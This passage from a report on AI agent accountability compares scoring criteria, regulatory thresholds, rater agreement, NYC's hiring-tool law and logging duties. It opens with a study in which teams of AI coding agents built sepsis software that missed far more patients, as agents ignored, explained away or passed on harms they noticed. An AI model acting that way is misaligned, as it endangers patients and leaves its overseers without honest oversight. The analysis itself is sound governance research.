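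Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, and responsibility can get lost between them as it does between people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on several tasks. In one, the agents built software that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager agent split the work into eight parts, and eight coding agents each did one.

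The instructions set two goals that no solution could meet together. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between missing too many cases and exceeding the budget.

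With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, software built by teams of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than software built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. But more capable models do not always have larger gaps. On the task of building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

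To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely to do these things, and agents that noticed a problem outside their own part often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models. It shrank to four after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, which account for 84% of it.

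That figure is a statistical estimate, and another factor, such as how well the manager divided the work, could have affected both the behaviours and the result. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The experiments with different team structures are better evidence. On the sepsis task, having coders review each other's work did not close the gap, and neither did telling each one it was personally responsible for safety. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, usually helped a lot. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

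Every coder had the tools to edit the shared files. If one competent fix would have been enough, any coder could have changed the outcome alone, and Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of them full responsibility, a score of 1. Most coders worked only on their own part. That was a reasonable way to follow their instructions, and an agent that rewrites everyone else's work can also cause harm.

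It is also hard to say which agent decided to miss so many patients. Each coder made choices about its own part, and the overall balance between cost and safety could emerge without any agent choosing it. In a hospital, the people to ask would be those who gave a team of agents two incompatible goals and let the agents settle the conflict. Appointing a safety lead among the agents would not change that, because the lead cannot answer to a patient's family. An accountable human is still needed, as the MIT and BCG article advises. The experiment suggests giving that person the authority to change any part of the system, since that authority made the safety lead effective.

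## Applying the criteria to the same cases

A criterion can look sound on a case that suits it. A fairer test is to score the same cases on all the criteria and see whether they agree. The report has already discussed these four, and some of the details here are invented:

- **Cash machine:** A customer with an empty account asks for £50, and the machine refuses. By the time the bank's staff look at its records that evening, it has refused 40 people.
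- **Credit score:** An applicant's score falls below the lender's cut-off, and a clerk confirms the refusal, as the clerk does in 97 of every 100 such cases. In a test with planted errors, the clerk caught two out of ten. The applicant loses the house they wanted to buy.
- **Munition:** A commander sends a drone against a tank formation. The tanks scatter, and the drone loses sight of them, searches the area and destroys a tank of the same model. Nobody can contact it after launch.
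- **Refund agent:** The agent has the goal "Resolve customer complaints quickly" and pays 300 refunds before the finance department's monthly check.

The scores below run from 0 to 10. A higher score means people settled less of the outcome in advance, checked less of it or can do less to repair it. The scores are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

| Case | Discretion left open | Weakness of human review | Cost of reversal | Unreviewed steps |
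|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 (40 refusals) |
| Credit score | 3 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Munition | 6 | 10 | 10 | 2 (1 strike) |
| Refund agent | 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 (300 refunds) |

The credit score gets 3 for discretion because the lender chose the cut-off but nobody chose how the model would treat this applicant's mix of circumstances. The munition gets 6 because the commander chose the area and the type of target but not the specific tank.

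Each criterion ranks the cases differently. Cost of reversal and unreviewed steps rank only two of the six pairs of cases in the same order. Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, the cash machine scores lowest for discretion and joint highest for weak review. Both scores are fair, because the bank's rule settles a refusal in advance, so nobody reviews it.

The credit score's results are harder to reconcile. It has no unreviewed steps, because the clerk confirmed every refusal, but it scores 8 for weak review, because the planted errors showed that the clerk would have missed most mistakes. The results differ because any approval counts as a review in the step count, whether or not the clerk would have caught an error.

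The step count also depends on the period measured. If that period covers only one customer, the cash machine and the refund agent each took one unreviewed step, and both would score 2, the same as the munition.

### Three ways to combine the scores

A regulator that wants one answer per case could require a system to meet every criterion. With a pass mark of 5, none of the four cases would qualify. The munition fails because it fired only once, and the refund agent fails because the retailer can recover the money or absorb the loss. An organisation could also easily escape this rule by bringing just one score below 5. If meeting any one criterion were enough, all four cases would qualify, including the cash machine.

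A weighted sum avoids this by letting a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. If cost of reversal has a weight of 0.4 and the other criteria 0.2 each, the munition's total is

0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

Here are the totals under three sets of weights:

| Case | Equal weights | Double weight on cost of reversal | Double weight on unreviewed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
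| Cash machine | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Credit score | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Munition | 7.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Refund agent | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

With equal weights, the munition and the refund agent tie. Doubling the weight on cost of reversal puts the munition well ahead, while doubling the weight on unreviewed steps puts the refund agent ahead. The cash machine and the credit score also swap places between these two weightings. Both weightings are plausible. A defence ministry would probably prefer the first and a retailer's auditor the second, and nothing about the cases shows who is right. An organisation that could set the weights after seeing the scores could therefore largely choose its own ranking.

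A weighted sum can also hide the most important fact about a system. With equal weights, a system that scored 10 for cost of reversal and 0 for everything else would total 2.5, less than the cash machine's total, even if its mistakes killed people. Canada's points system for government software has the same weakness.

The third option is to drop the single answer and give each duty its own threshold:

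| Duty | Trigger | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action beforehand | Cost of reversal of 8 or more | Munition |
| People affected can ask for a human review afterwards | Weakness of review of 7 or more, and cost of reversal below 8 | Cash machine, credit score, refund agent |
| A named person signs the instructions and answers for them | Discretion of 5 or more | Munition, refund agent |
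| Staff check a sample of completed actions | Unreviewed steps of 5 or more | Cash machine, refund agent |

This approach seems the best of the three. The munition needs approval in advance because a later review can't undo a strike, while the bank's customer only needs someone they can phone. Regulators would still argue about where to set each threshold, but a mistake in one would affect only the duty tied to it.

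IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, is broadly similar. It lists reversibility among the factors that affect how much harm an agent could do, and autonomy among those that affect how likely an error is, but it doesn't weight them. It also suggests requiring a person's approval for some actions, including high-stakes and irreversible actions, purchases above a user-set limit, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The retailer could apply the last idea by holding any refund more than twice the usual size for approval.

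### Agreement between assessors

Thresholds don't help much if the scores depend on who gives them. Suppose two assessors each sort the same 200 actions into "autonomous" and "not autonomous", and they agree on 170, or 85%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because each assessor calls only 20% of the actions autonomous. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "autonomous" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of actions and "not autonomous" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68%.

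Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which uses it to check the grading of coding agents, gives the formula as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For these assessors, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. They achieved roughly half of the agreement that chance left available.

The full results show where they disagreed:

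| | Second assessor: autonomous | Second assessor: not autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: autonomous** | 25 | 15 |
| **First assessor: not autonomous** | 15 | 145 |

Most of the assessors' agreement concerns the 145 actions that neither called autonomous. Of the 55 actions that at least one assessor called autonomous, they agreed on only 25. If the label triggered a duty, the company's obligations for the other 30 would depend on which assessor reviewed them.

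Kappa depends on how common the label is. With the same 85% agreement, kappa would be 0.70 if each assessor called half the actions autonomous, but only 0.17 if each called 10% autonomous. This matters for AI agents because most of their tool calls are routine and few deserve attention.

Kappa also depends on how much the researcher counts small disagreements. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. They gave the same score to five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 when every disagreement counted equally, 0.63 when larger ones counted for more, and 0.74 when the penalty grew with the square of the gap. The raters had committed to the last method before comparing their scores, which is good practice. The paper also reports the plain count of five out of seven, which is more informative with so few items.

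Researchers have published few such figures for ratings of autonomy. Cihon and colleagues reported an overall figure of 0.64 for ten applications, using Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters. Their raters struggled to decide when logs meant for developers gave users any real view of the agent. They also could not always tell whether an agent in a restricted environment could still reach other systems through an outside service.

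*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports a much higher kappa, 0.94, for researchers who sorted software developers' answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI onto a five-level scale. This kappa uses the squared penalty, which counts near misses as only small disagreements. The task was also easier, because the researchers only had to understand written answers, not work out what a system could do. People can probably apply a five-level scale consistently if they have the same clear facts.

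*AgentStripes* (2026) gives some support to this, although it rates the maturity of AI agents rather than their autonomy. It separately tested how changing the evidence affects the ratings. When two panels of judges worked from different evidence files, they gave the agent the same overall level in 11 of 22 cases. When a new panel worked from the same file, the level matched in all eight cases. Eight is a small sample, but a further test that kept the file the same produced 27 matches out of 30.

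The panels with different files agreed more than their overall levels suggest. Where both rated the same capability, 84% of their ratings were identical and nearly all the rest were one step apart. More than half of all the differences arose because one panel rated a capability that the other did not assess. Combining many ratings into one level turned these modest differences into different overall levels half the time, which is another reason to keep separate thresholds.

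### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried out a loose definition on real employers. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must get an independent audit of it for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city's rules say that this happens when an employer:

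- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The second condition depends on how an employer describes its process. Suppose a tool's score counts for 40% of the hiring decision and three interviews count for 20% each. The score has more weight than any other criterion, so the law applies. If the employer adds up the interviews and calls them one criterion worth 60%, the law no longer applies, although every candidate gets the same result as before.

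For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers in autumn 2023, as if they were applying for jobs. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with no report might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have judged that its tool fell outside the definition. Nobody outside the company could tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance". The study therefore could not show that there was mass evasion, although the low counts suggest it.

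Employers' replies suggest that many took the third route or had nothing to report. Of the 26 that responded to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered. Others told candidates they did not rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law. One company had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York, so the law did change some behaviour.

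The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. They compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors in a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it.

The city did little to check any of this. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that about 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024 and that the city had taken no enforcement action. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's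 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department in charge.

City staff reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. If the state found problems at 17 different companies, including the one the city flagged, the two reviews agreed on 16 of the 32, and kappa would be about 0.06, barely better than chance. The city had a workbook for these reviews, but the Comptroller found that staff had not used it, so its written criteria could not have made their assessments more consistent.

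*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also does not specify whether auditors should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A tool might treat men and women equally while recruiters overrule it mostly in favor of men, and only an audit of the whole process would find that.

Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities. But inspectors will still have to determine how much weight each employer gives a score. *Null Compliance* proposes covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says about its use. Inspectors could check this by examining the product. The rule would cover some scores that recruiters ignore, but employers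 couldn't avoid it by interpreting it in their own favor.

### Gaming the criteria

An organisation that knows the criteria can try to improve its scores without changing what happens to people. The cheapest method is to add a reviewer in name only. If the retailer pays a clerk to approve each refund in two seconds, 300 refunds take ten minutes a month. The agent's score for unreviewed steps then drops from 8 to 0, its equally weighted total falls from 7.0 to 5.0, and the retailer no longer has to check a sample of completed refunds, even though every bad refund still goes out.

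To prevent this, an assessor could count an action as reviewed only if the reviewer has caught at least half of the errors in a planted-error test. The retailer's clerk would fail, and so would the lender's, who caught two out of ten. If the lender's clerk confirmed 40 refusals between proper checks, the credit score would then get 5 for unreviewed steps instead of 0, the same as the cash machine. IMDA also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight works, but gives no method for them. It advises keeping approval requests short, without long logs or raw data. Short requests are easier to read, but a planted-error test becomes more necessary because they may leave out the detail a reviewer needs to spot a mistake.

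Organisations can also split a decision into parts that each look minor. If refunds above £100 need approval, an agent can avoid it by paying £240 as three refunds of £80. Similarly, an employer might use five recruitment screening tools in a row, each of which rejects 20% of the applicants it receives. Of 1,000 applicants, about 328 get through (1,000 × 0.8⁵). Together the tools have rejected about two-thirds of the applicants, but the employer can truthfully say that no tool rejected more than a fifth of those it received.

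A decision can be split up unintentionally. A talk abstract from Software Architecture Gathering (2026), a conference for software designers, describes decisions that emerge from "a chain of micro-authorisations", none of which looked consequential at the time. In either case, the remedy is to add up everything that happened to the same person over a fixed period and apply the threshold to the total. This is harder when different companies handle the parts, as in the SCHUFA case, because no company holds the whole record.

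As a third trick, the retailer could add "Never break company policy" to the agent's instructions, then claim that it left the agent no discretion and that the agent disobeyed. The instruction technically forbids every improper refund, but it doesn't specify what the policy is for a faulty item on day 45. An assessor should give credit only for instructions that settle the kind of case in question, and should check whether the payment system enforced them.

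### Records that the criteria need

Assessors can apply these criteria only if somebody kept the right records at the time. For the refund agent, they would need roughly the following:

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The exact wording in force, who wrote it, and the agent's permissions | How much discretion the agent had |
| Options | The tools and data available to the agent, and any alternatives it listed | Whether it could have done something else |
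| Approvals | Who approved, what their screen showed, and their results on planted errors | Whether review had any effect |
| Timing | When the agent proposed the refund, when a person approved it, when the money left, and when someone noticed a problem | Length of review, unreviewed steps and cost of reversal |

Timing is the easiest of these criteria to record, and it is very informative. If the agent proposed a refund at 10:14:02 and the clerk approved it at 10:14:04, the two-second gap is strong evidence that the clerk did not read the complaint. The options the agent had are the hardest to record. The list of tools and data available to the agent is better evidence of them than its own account, which may be unreliable.

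IMDA recommends most of this. Companies should log an agent's plan and reasoning, trace each step of its work and exchanges with other agents, and prioritize risky actions such as payments and database changes. Each agent should have its own identity, which the company can tie to a person or department. The company should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and what authority that user had delegated to it. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. These delegation records would be especially useful for assigning responsibility, because they connect an action that nobody reviewed to the person who allowed it. However, the framework is only guidance, and each company chooses what to log according to its own aims.

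The EU AI Act is stricter but covers fewer cases. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and let people monitor how the system operates. Of the four cases, only the credit score clearly belongs to a high-risk category. The Act excludes purely military systems, a cash machine that follows a fixed rule probably isn't AI under its definition, and customer refunds are not on its high-risk list.

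Even for high-risk systems, the Act mostly leaves open which events to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Similar logs for credit scoring would show who confirmed each refusal, and a timestamp on each confirmation would show how quickly they did it.

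Both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is long enough for the retailer's monthly check, but if a job applicant learns a year later that software rejected them, the employer may already have deleted the log.
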